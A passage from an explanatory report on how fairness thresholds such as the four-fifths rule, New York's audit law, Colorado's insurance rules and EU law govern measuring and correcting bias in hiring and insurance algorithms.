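Selective employers also fail the ratio more easily. Raghavan and Kim compare a process that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails, at 0.75, and the second passes, at 0.81, although the second rejects 17 more black applicants in every hundred than it would at the white rate. Comparing rejection rates instead of success rates can also reverse a result. The employer whose test passed 40% of men and 30% of women fails at 0.75, but it rejected 60% of men and 70% of women, and 60 divided by 70 is 0.86, which passes. In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court of Justice also left unclear which rates to compare.

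Many hiring tools only score applicants, and the employer decides what to do with the scores. If women's scores are distributed differently from men's, the ratio of their selection rates depends on the cutoff, so a company can look for a cutoff at which the groups happen to pass at similar rates. The women who pass may still be near the bottom of the ranking that a manager reads next. Tools that write a summary of each candidate have no selection rate to compare.

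Raghavan and Kim want developers to keep comparing selection rates, which can reveal a problem that deserves investigation, but to combine this comparison with other measures while a model is still in development. At that stage the developer has records of people's actual outcomes and can check, for example, whether the model predicts less accurately for one group. A court reviewing a past hiring decision usually cannot do this, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

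### New York's audits without a pass mark

New York City adopted the comparison but left out the threshold. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that relies substantially on an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

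The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each group by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants.

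The combined groups are an improvement on most fairness toolkits. The tool described earlier shortlisted half of the majority applicants of each sex, 60% of minority men and 40% of minority women. Comparing all women with all men gives an impact ratio of 0.96, which looks fair. A New York audit would list minority women separately, with an impact ratio of 0.67.

The rule for scores works less well. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, meaning parity. If the employer then interviews the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women are only a quarter as likely as men to get an interview, a disparity the published ratio would not show.

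Local Law 144 requires employers to disclose a tool's impact ratios, but no ratio, however low, makes the tool unlawful. The city's guidance confirms that an employer need not take any particular action in response to an audit. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although anyone suing under ordinary discrimination law could use that ratio as evidence. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a similar standard for Europe, in which a company reports its figures and others judge them. This approach avoids setting a permitted level of discrimination, and in principle it should produce comparable data for researchers.

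The rule produced very little data. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a jobseeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some will not have used an automated tool, and others may have used one that did not influence decisions enough to count. The employer makes that assessment itself and does not have to publish it. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt. This discretion also makes the published audits a poor sample, because an employer that receives a bad result has a reason to decide that its managers, not the software, make the decisions.

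The city did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors identified at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. They could only call these cases potential because, like the students, they had trouble establishing which tools the law covered. Even so, a gap this large gives employers little reason to worry about enforcement.

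New York's formula was therefore clearer than most, and it measured some disparities that other tests miss, but there is no good evidence that most employers covered by the law followed it. For anyone who favours disclosure over thresholds, the lesson is that the duty to disclose should be broader. If the law had required every employer with a hiring tool to register it, even if only to explain why no audit was necessary, the students could have told which employers were exempt and which had failed to report.

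### Colorado's thresholds for insurers

Colorado's insurance regulator came closer to setting a threshold designed for algorithms. A 2021 state law forbids insurers to use outside data about consumers, or models built on such data, in ways that unfairly discriminate. In September 2023 the regulator published a draft rule on how life insurers should test for such discrimination.

Insurers usually do not know their applicants' race, so the draft required them to estimate it using the method the CFPB had endorsed for lenders, with first names added. The insurer would then compare approval rates, after adjusting for a few permitted factors such as age. If the difference between a group's rate and that of white applicants was statistically significant and at least five percentage points, the insurer would have to investigate which outside data contributed to the gap. For prices, the threshold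 was a 5% difference in the premium for the same amount of cover.

Under Colorado's draft, a gap of more than five points triggered more testing but did not necessarily mean that the insurer had discriminated. The agencies had originally intended the four-fifths rule to work in a similar way. But the two thresholds often flag different gaps. The comparison below ignores the draft's adjustments and assumes that every gap is statistically significant.

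| Favourable rates | Ratio | Below four-fifths? | Gap in points | Reaches five points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 30% | 0.75 | Yes | 10 | Yes |
| 40% and 32% | 0.80 | No | 8 | Yes |
| 2% and 1.5% | 0.75 | Yes | 0.5 | No |
| 90% and 73% | 0.81 | No | 17 | Yes |

Measuring a gap in percentage points suits life insurance, where companies approve most applicants. It would be useless in hiring when an employer rejects nearly all applicants, because one that hired 4% of men and no women would stay below Colorado's five-point trigger. Neither that number nor 0.8 is a general measure of unfairness, and a toolkit that applied the five points in every field would repeat the mistake earlier toolkits made with 0.8.

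Errors in estimating race can also distort the measured gap. Suppose an insurer approves 80% of white applicants and 72% of black applicants, and one in five people in each estimated group actually belongs to the other. If the errors are unrelated to who gets approved, the measured rates are 78.4% and 73.6%. The gap shrinks from eight points to 4.8, and the insurer has nothing to investigate. Names and addresses identify some people's race much better than others', so real errors are unlikely to be so evenly spread, and the bias in the result would be harder to predict.

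The regulation Colorado adopted for life insurers in 2023, and extended to car and health insurers in 2025, does not include the five-point or 5% thresholds. It requires insurers to have a governance framework, keep an inventory of their models and outside data, and document how they test for unfair discrimination. An insurer can choose its own testing method but has to explain it to the regulator. Researchers can still use the draft thresholds as a worked example of what a regulator might ask for.

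Colorado's broader AI Act, which the governor signed in May 2024, contained no number either. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Companies that ran a risk management programme and carried out impact assessments would be presumed to have taken such care. This is similar to the EU's approach and would have left the choice of metric to the same people. The Act was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators delayed it to the end of June 2026, before anyone could learn what reasonable care meant.

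### How long the guidance lasted

A researcher who builds a method around an official number also needs the number to stay official for a few years. The four-fifths rule was stable for almost half a century, but its position has deteriorated quickly since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order directed the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate impact claims a lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026).

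Agencies then began to remove disparate impact from their rules. In December 2025 the Justice Department ended disparate impact liability under its regulations for Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money (CBS News, *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* describes the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, as the latest agency to give up such cases. The consumer finance regulator has also abandoned disparate impact in lending.

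The Justice Department did the most damage to the Uniform Guidelines on 9 June 2026, when it issued an opinion that they are unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues mainly that employers who fear liability will adjust their decisions by race to make the statistics look right, because almost every job requirement affects some group more than another. It concludes that the government may not pressure employers into doing that.

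Raghavan and Kim had also worried that employers could adjust their statistics to pass the test while real discrimination continued. The Office of Legal Counsel regards the adjustment itself as discrimination. They and the Office all assume that a number changes what employers do, which the agencies did not claim in 1978. If the Office is right, a developer who trains a model to reach 0.8 may create a legal problem instead of solving one, depending on how the law treats corrections that consider race.

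The opinion would also make the ratio matter less in court. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that aptitude tests and similar requirements are related to the job, and would ask employers to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it. A hiring tool with a ratio of 0.5 could survive a legal challenge if its maker could plausibly explain why it was useful.

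Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarises a rebuttal by former leaders of the EEOC and other agencies. They argue that decades of Supreme Court decisions have allowed disparate impact and the ban on intentional discrimination to operate together. They also object that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. That is a serious weakness in an opinion about what the Constitution requires, though the present Court might be more receptive to Scalia's view than the earlier Court was.

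Within weeks, the opinion led OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, to remove references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. OPM kept the requirement that selection methods be related to the job. In *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, NT Lakis gives the effective date as 31 July and expects little direct effect on private employers.

National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the commission planned to go further and rescind its interpretive guidelines on selection procedures, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. A separate EEOC proposal would end the duty to keep records of selection by race, sex and ethnicity. Agencies often miss projected dates, and the latest reported step is the White House review that Law360 described. Even if the EEOC completes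 the rescission, it would not bind the other agencies that issued the Guidelines, according to the EEOC's summary.

Employers may be worse off without the Guidelines. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, so private plaintiffs can still sue, and some states are strengthening their own rules. National Law Review points out that the Guidelines gave employers an accepted method for proving that a test was justified. If the EEOC withdraws them, employers could still be liable, but that method would lose its official backing. The loss of records would matter more to researchers. They could still compare men's and women's selection rates without the Guidelines, but only if the employer recorded how many of each it tested.

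The toolkits have no comparable procedure for withdrawing a threshold. Code and tutorials that cite the EEOC for the 0.8 threshold can circulate for years after the EEOC abandons it. A developer in Europe who inherits such code would rely on a number that never applied there and that the US agencies that set it are trying to abolish.

The same political change has affected research directly. In March 2025 Wired reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, had told scientists working with its AI Safety Institute to remove mentions of "AI fairness". That month, more than 200 researchers signed *Affirming the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*, an open letter stating that AI can worsen bias and discrimination, and that governments should enact "appropriate guardrails and governance" to identify and reduce the harm.

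Hendrix (2025), in *Researchers Defend the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*, interviewed three of the letter's signatories. One was Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the 2015 paper that turned the four-fifths rule into a formula. He recalled a time when even reporters doubted that the problem was real, and said that researchers did not want to return to it. Nathan Matias, who also worked on the New York study, said the signatories had designed the letter so that a member of a funding panel or a journal's review committee could produce it when somebody questioned whether bias in AI was worth studying.

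Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, stressed that the concern was neither radical nor partisan, and thought people mostly disagreed about which groups to focus on. The signatories defended a consensus that the problem exists, but that consensus does not include a metric or a threshold. In 2025 they asked the government only to let them keep working on the question.

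## Does the law allow the corrections that fairness research proposes?

A developer who knows that a gap is too large still needs a lawful way to close it. Most correction methods use people's sex or ethnic origin at some stage, and discrimination law generally forbids decisions based on those characteristics. The US Justice Department already considers it discrimination to adjust decisions by race to improve the statistics. EU law permits more but restricts some of the same methods.

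### Three kinds of correction

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a tool gives each of them a score out of 100. The employer plans to interview everyone who scores at least 60, which is 40 men and 28 women. It then decides to keep the total at 68 but interview 34 men and 34 women. Six men lose an interview, and six women gain one.

The quickest method is to give each group its own cut-off. If 34 men score at least 63 and 34 women score at least 57, the employer can use those scores as the cut-offs without changing the model. Hardt and his co-authors proposed group cut-offs to achieve equalised odds.

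A developer can instead change the training objective. Training normally searches for the model that makes the fewest errors. The developer adds a penalty for the gap between the groups:

$$\text{minimise} \quad \text{errors} + \lambda \times \left| P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid \text{man}) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid \text{woman}) \right|$$

The value of λ determines how much accuracy the developer will give up to shrink the gap. Training requires data on each person's sex, but the finished model doesn't have to take sex as an input. It might close the gap by giving more weight to qualifications that women hold more often, and every applicant would then face the same cut-off.

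Developers can also change the data. They might add records from an underrepresented group, give its records more weight, or replace the outcome that the model learns to predict. If the tool learned from managers' appraisals, the developer could retrain it on the results of a practical test. Nobody would know in advance whether the new model would choose 34 from each group.

### Whether the six men have a complaint

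Under separate cut-offs, a man who scored 62 loses his interview while a woman who scored 57 gets one. The employer would have interviewed a woman with his score. On the face of it, the employer treated him less favourably on grounds of sex, and its good intentions are no defence to direct discrimination.

Men other than the six could also complain. A man who scored 58 would have missed out under the single cut-off too, so the correction did not change his result, but a woman with 58 now gets an interview. Even if the employer paid for more interviews, keeping all 40 men and lowering only the women's cut-off until 40 women passed, he would still miss out because of his sex.

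These complaints assume that the scores mean the same thing for men and women. Suppose the managers whose appraisals trained the tool had underrated women, so that a woman who scores 57 is as suited to the job as a man who scores 63. The six men would then have owed their interviews to the managers' bias, and the employer would have taken away an advantage they should not have had.

*The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) argues that people who describe every correction as preferential treatment overlook that the tool itself may discriminate, because they assume that the data, the model and the decision rule were neutral before anyone intervened. The legality of a correction therefore depends partly on whether the employer is compensating for inequality in society, which EU lawyers call positive action, or preventing its own tool from discriminating.

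### The limits on positive action

The EU directives let member states adopt measures to "prevent or compensate for disadvantages" linked to a protected characteristic, but mostly do not require them to. Whether an employer may use such measures depends on national law, and some countries' rules on positive action do not cover private companies.

The Court of Justice generally accepts outreach, such as advertising a job where more women will see it. It is much stricter about preferences in selection:

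- In *Kalanke* (1995), a man and a woman were equally qualified for a post as section manager. The employer chose the woman because women were under-represented at that pay level. The Court found this unlawful because the rule gave women "absolute and unconditional priority".
- In *Marschall* (1997), the Court accepted a preference for equally qualified women because the employer would assess every candidate individually, and reasons specific to a man could tip the balance in his favour. Lawyers call this a saving clause.
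- In *Badeck* (2000), the Court allowed a minimum percentage of women based on their share of the graduates and students in each discipline, but again insisted on an objective assessment of each candidate.
- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court rejected a university policy that allowed the hiring of a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

If the scores are a sound measure of merit, the separate cut-offs fail under *Abrahamsson*, because each of the six women scored lower than each of the six men. They also fail under *Kalanke*, because the software applies the preference automatically.

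Weerts and colleagues think a tie-breaker might be lawful. An employer could treat candidates as equally qualified when their scores differ by no more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or five points on the employer's scale, and then prefer the under-represented group. All 12 people whose results changed scored between 57 and 62, so the employer could treat everyone in that range as equally qualified and fill the last places with women. This would produce the same shortlist as the separate cut-offs.

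The law could treat the two procedures differently even though the same people get interviews. To rely on the tie-breaker, the employer would need evidence that a five-point difference is too small to matter, such as scores that vary by that much when people retake the assessment. A developer who simply widened the range until the numbers came out equal would have no such evidence. Someone would also have to review the men in the range individually and be willing to interview some of them, so the final split might be 35 to 33.

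Researchers disagree about whether making the correction earlier makes it easier to justify legally. In *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hacker and co-authors infer from *Badeck* and *Marschall* that changes to the data or training are easier to justify than changes to a model's output. They also suggest an "attenuated *Marschall* standard", which would allow a correction at any stage if a person meaningfully scrutinised the results.

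Weerts and colleagues give less weight to the stage at which a correction is made. When base rates differ, any method that optimises for demographic parity or equalised odds must treat some people with similar prospects differently, which they call a "hidden" quota. If the training penalty equalises the shortlist at the same 68 places, men still lose six interviews. Although the penalty could still be unlawful, it is harder to challenge in court than two separate cut-offs, because a rejected man would struggle to show how it changed his score.

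### Correcting a tool's own bias

Weerts and colleagues argue that the positive action cases should not apply when a developer corrects biased measurement. If a recruiter's prejudiced decisions are discriminatory, so is a model that reproduces them, and an employer who removes the prejudice is only obeying the law. Hacker and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion, because the limits on positive action would otherwise force employers to discriminate.

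The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights accepted this reasoning in its decision on Breeze, the dating app. The developers had asked whether adjusting the algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as everyone else would be preferential treatment, and the Institute decided that it would not. This is the most encouraging decision for fairness researchers because the Institute approved something close to demographic parity. But a dating app can recommend one person more often without taking a job from another, and the Institute's view does not bind the Court of Justice.

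In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth give a further argument for correction by challenging the consensus that biased software mainly discriminates indirectly. Kelly-Lyth explains the two forms of direct discrimination in *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (2023). Discrimination is *inherent* if a tool uses a criterion inseparable from a protected characteristic, such as by scoring applicants from a girls' school lower. It is *subjective* if the characteristic influences a decision-maker, consciously or not. Adams-Prassl et al. argue that a tool which has learned its preferences from biased recruiters is equivalent to a person with an unconscious bias.

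If courts agreed, objective justification would be unavailable. An employer could not defend uncorrected scores by showing that they accurately predict managers' appraisals, and would have to correct the tool or stop using it. Britain's Supreme Court has recognised that unconscious bias can be direct discrimination, but Kelly-Lyth acknowledges that the Court of Justice has been less explicit.

It can also be hard to separate a learned prejudice from a real skill. In one of Kelly-Lyth's examples, a tool finds that slow speech and active verbs predict good sales. If clients prefer to buy from men, and men speak this way more often, the tool is partly predicting which salespeople clients like. Clients' preferences do not excuse discrimination, but the sales figures do not show how much those preferences contributed to a person's success.

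Kelly-Lyth suggests that even where direct discrimination is not an issue, the duty to use the least discriminatory alternative arguably requires employers to make reasonable efforts to reduce a tool's bias.

The same strict rules protect men from a badly designed correction. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) propose a two-part check for inherent discrimination. *Proxy capacity* means the model contains a criterion inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. *Proxy use* means the model applies that criterion in a way that treats somebody worse. They intend the check to find warning signs, and a model that passes could still discriminate. Repeating the check after a correction would be sensible, because a training penalty could close the gap by marking down boys' schools.

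An employer who says it is correcting bias also needs evidence from outside the training data. For the medical algorithm that used spending as a measure of need, Weerts and colleagues suggest comparing spending with the number of chronic conditions each patient has. The employer could similarly compare managers' appraisals with the results of a practical test.

Even then, equal selection may go too far. Suppose accurate scores would have selected 37 men and 31 women. Reducing the number of men from 40 to 37 corrects an error, but reducing it further to 34, so that equal numbers of men and women are selected, is positive action. An algorithm that optimises for demographic parity does not distinguish between the two. Weerts and her co-authors therefore prefer corrections that address the cause of the bias, such as predicting a better outcome, collecting data differently, or modelling how the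 bias arose.

That preference is hard to reconcile with *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, in which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend "bias transforming" metrics to achieve substantive equality. The directives may well share that aim, but the Court has restricted the means of achieving it. A developer can safely use such a metric to find a gap, but needs a separate justification for forcing the gap to zero.

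Corrections that improve accuracy for a poorly served group are easier to defend. If a tool makes more errors about women because it has few records of them, giving those records more weight may improve its predictions for women without making them worse for men. But if men and women succeed at different rates, the extra weight can also distort the scores, so the developer has to check that a given score still means the same chance of success for both.

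### The American answer

In the United States, the six men would allege disparate treatment. An employer that deliberately sets a lower cut-off for women has the intent this claim requires, whatever its motive. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also specifically forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A shortlisting score looks very much like the result of an employment test.

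The timing of a correction matters more in the United States than in Europe. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did much better than black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to offer everyone a fair opportunity. A developer who improves the training data before anyone applies is therefore in a much better legal position than an employer who changes a shortlist after seeing it.

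Two American legal scholars, whose work Weerts and colleagues discuss, defend some uses of protected characteristics in design. Deborah Hellman argues that if a feature predicts well for one group and poorly for another, a developer may use it for the first group alone without committing disparate treatment. By her argument, if career breaks predicted poor performance among white applicants but not among black applicants, a model could count breaks against white applicants only. Pauline Kim argues that a model may use group membership during training, because methods such as oversampling remove a bias that would otherwise make the process unfair, but that it may not use group membership when it assesses individuals.

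Kim's distinction fits *Ricci* better. Hellman's version may be more accurate for both groups, but the white applicant with a career break would still get a lower score than a black applicant with an identical CV. If they were competing for the same interview, a judge would probably think the white applicant had been harmed.

Both arguments became harder to rely on after June 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. The case did not concern employment or software, but Weerts and colleagues note that the Court made broad statements of principle about the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which could affect affirmative action more generally. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court held that members of a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard of proof under Title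 VII. The six men could therefore sue on the same terms as the women.

The Justice Department's 2026 opinion goes further and objects to employers adjusting their selections by race to raise the four-fifths ratio. The original shortlist shows what the same kind of adjustment by sex involves. It has 28 women and 40 men, a ratio of 0.70. To reach 0.8 with the same 68 places, the employer must give at least three of the men's places to women. The courts have not settled how far the department's objection applies to the design of a model, and *Problematizing the role of artificial intelligence in hiring and organizational inequalities*, a review of research on hiring, still lists the legality of "algorithmic affirmative action" as an open question.

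For a hiring tool, the methods therefore compare roughly as follows:

| Correction | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a better outcome or collect better data | Safest | Safest |
| Give more weight to records from a poorly served group | Probably lawful if nobody loses accuracy | Probably lawful, but less certain since 2023 |
| Penalise unequal selection rates in training | Disputed: prevention or hidden quota | Disputed, with greater risk |
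| Prefer one group to break ties, with individual review | Lawful if it meets the conditions for positive action | Doubtful |
| Set different cut-offs for each group | Usually unlawful, unless it demonstrably corrects biased scores | Banned for employment tests |

Fairness researchers study the methods near the bottom of the table extensively because those methods guarantee a result on the chosen metric. The safest correction doesn't guarantee one, so a researcher who uses it may have to publish a smaller improvement.

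### Sensitive data and the GDPR

Every method in the table requires somebody to find the gap first, and to do that they must know who belongs to which group. The GDPR generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and trade union membership, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so the employer could count men and women relatively easily, but it would need one of the exceptions to compare ethnic groups.

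In *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations*, Ruohonen (2024) considered several scenarios for developers of recruitment software. Asking applicants for consent would probably fail, because regulators do not consider consent freely given when an employer has so much more power than the applicant. To correct bias by age or gender, the developers could rely on their legal obligations. For ethnic origin, they could use the exception in the AI Act, but they could not reuse the data for marketing or share them with overseas specialists in bias.

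Ruohonen was writing about Article 10(5) of the original Act. The European Union replaced it in July 2026 with Article 4a, which keeps the restrictions behind those answers. A provider of a high-risk system may "exceptionally" process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary for its duties to detect and correct bias under Article 10. It must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
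- The provider limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the provider documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

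The old rule covered only providers of high-risk systems, whereas Article 4a also covers organisations that use those systems, and the providers and users of all other AI systems and models. Those newly covered must meet the same conditions, and the bias must be likely to cause one of the harms listed in Article 10. An employer can now test a hiring tool on its own applicants, using its own cut-off. Legislators also made the permission available before the duties on high-risk systems begin, so that companies could prepare.

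### What the data protection authorities wanted

The Commission had proposed a looser version. On 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, responded to it in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*. They supported the extension in principle, because uncorrected bias could harm more people than the use of the data would, but they asked for several changes.

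| Request in January 2026 | Final text |
|---|---|
| Require strict necessity, where the Commission had proposed only necessity | Strict necessity applies to everyone the article covers |
| Outside high-risk systems, limit the permission to sufficiently serious risks | The bias must be likely to cause one of the listed harms, with no separate test of seriousness |
| Give examples of lower-risk systems that need such data | The preamble gives one, software that scores applications for public permits |
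| Clarify whether "may" implies a duty to look for bias | The article keeps "may" and adds that it creates no obligation |

The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in its summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), that both the Council and the Parliament restored the strict necessity test. The authorities therefore got most of what they wanted, but a company with a low-risk system still has to judge for itself whether a possible bias is serious enough to justify collecting data on people's ethnic origin.

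Article 4a permits a company to use the data, but it does not create an exception to discrimination law. It also makes some corrections more practical than others. Separate cut-offs by ethnic origin require the employer to know each applicant's origin when deciding, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete the data once the bias is corrected. A correction during training needs the data only until the model is finished. Even that may be difficult because companies often keep retraining models after release, as Ruohonen points out. A company that had deleted its records would have to collect new ones to check the next version.

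The ban on access by other parties is the most serious obstacle for university researchers, who depend on companies for data. Under Article 4a, a bank could not give them records of its customers' ethnic origins. The researchers could instead send the bank their code, ask its staff to run the tests, and receive summary figures that identify nobody. If they had to see the records, they would need another exception, such as the GDPR's provision for scientific research, which depends on further EU or national law.
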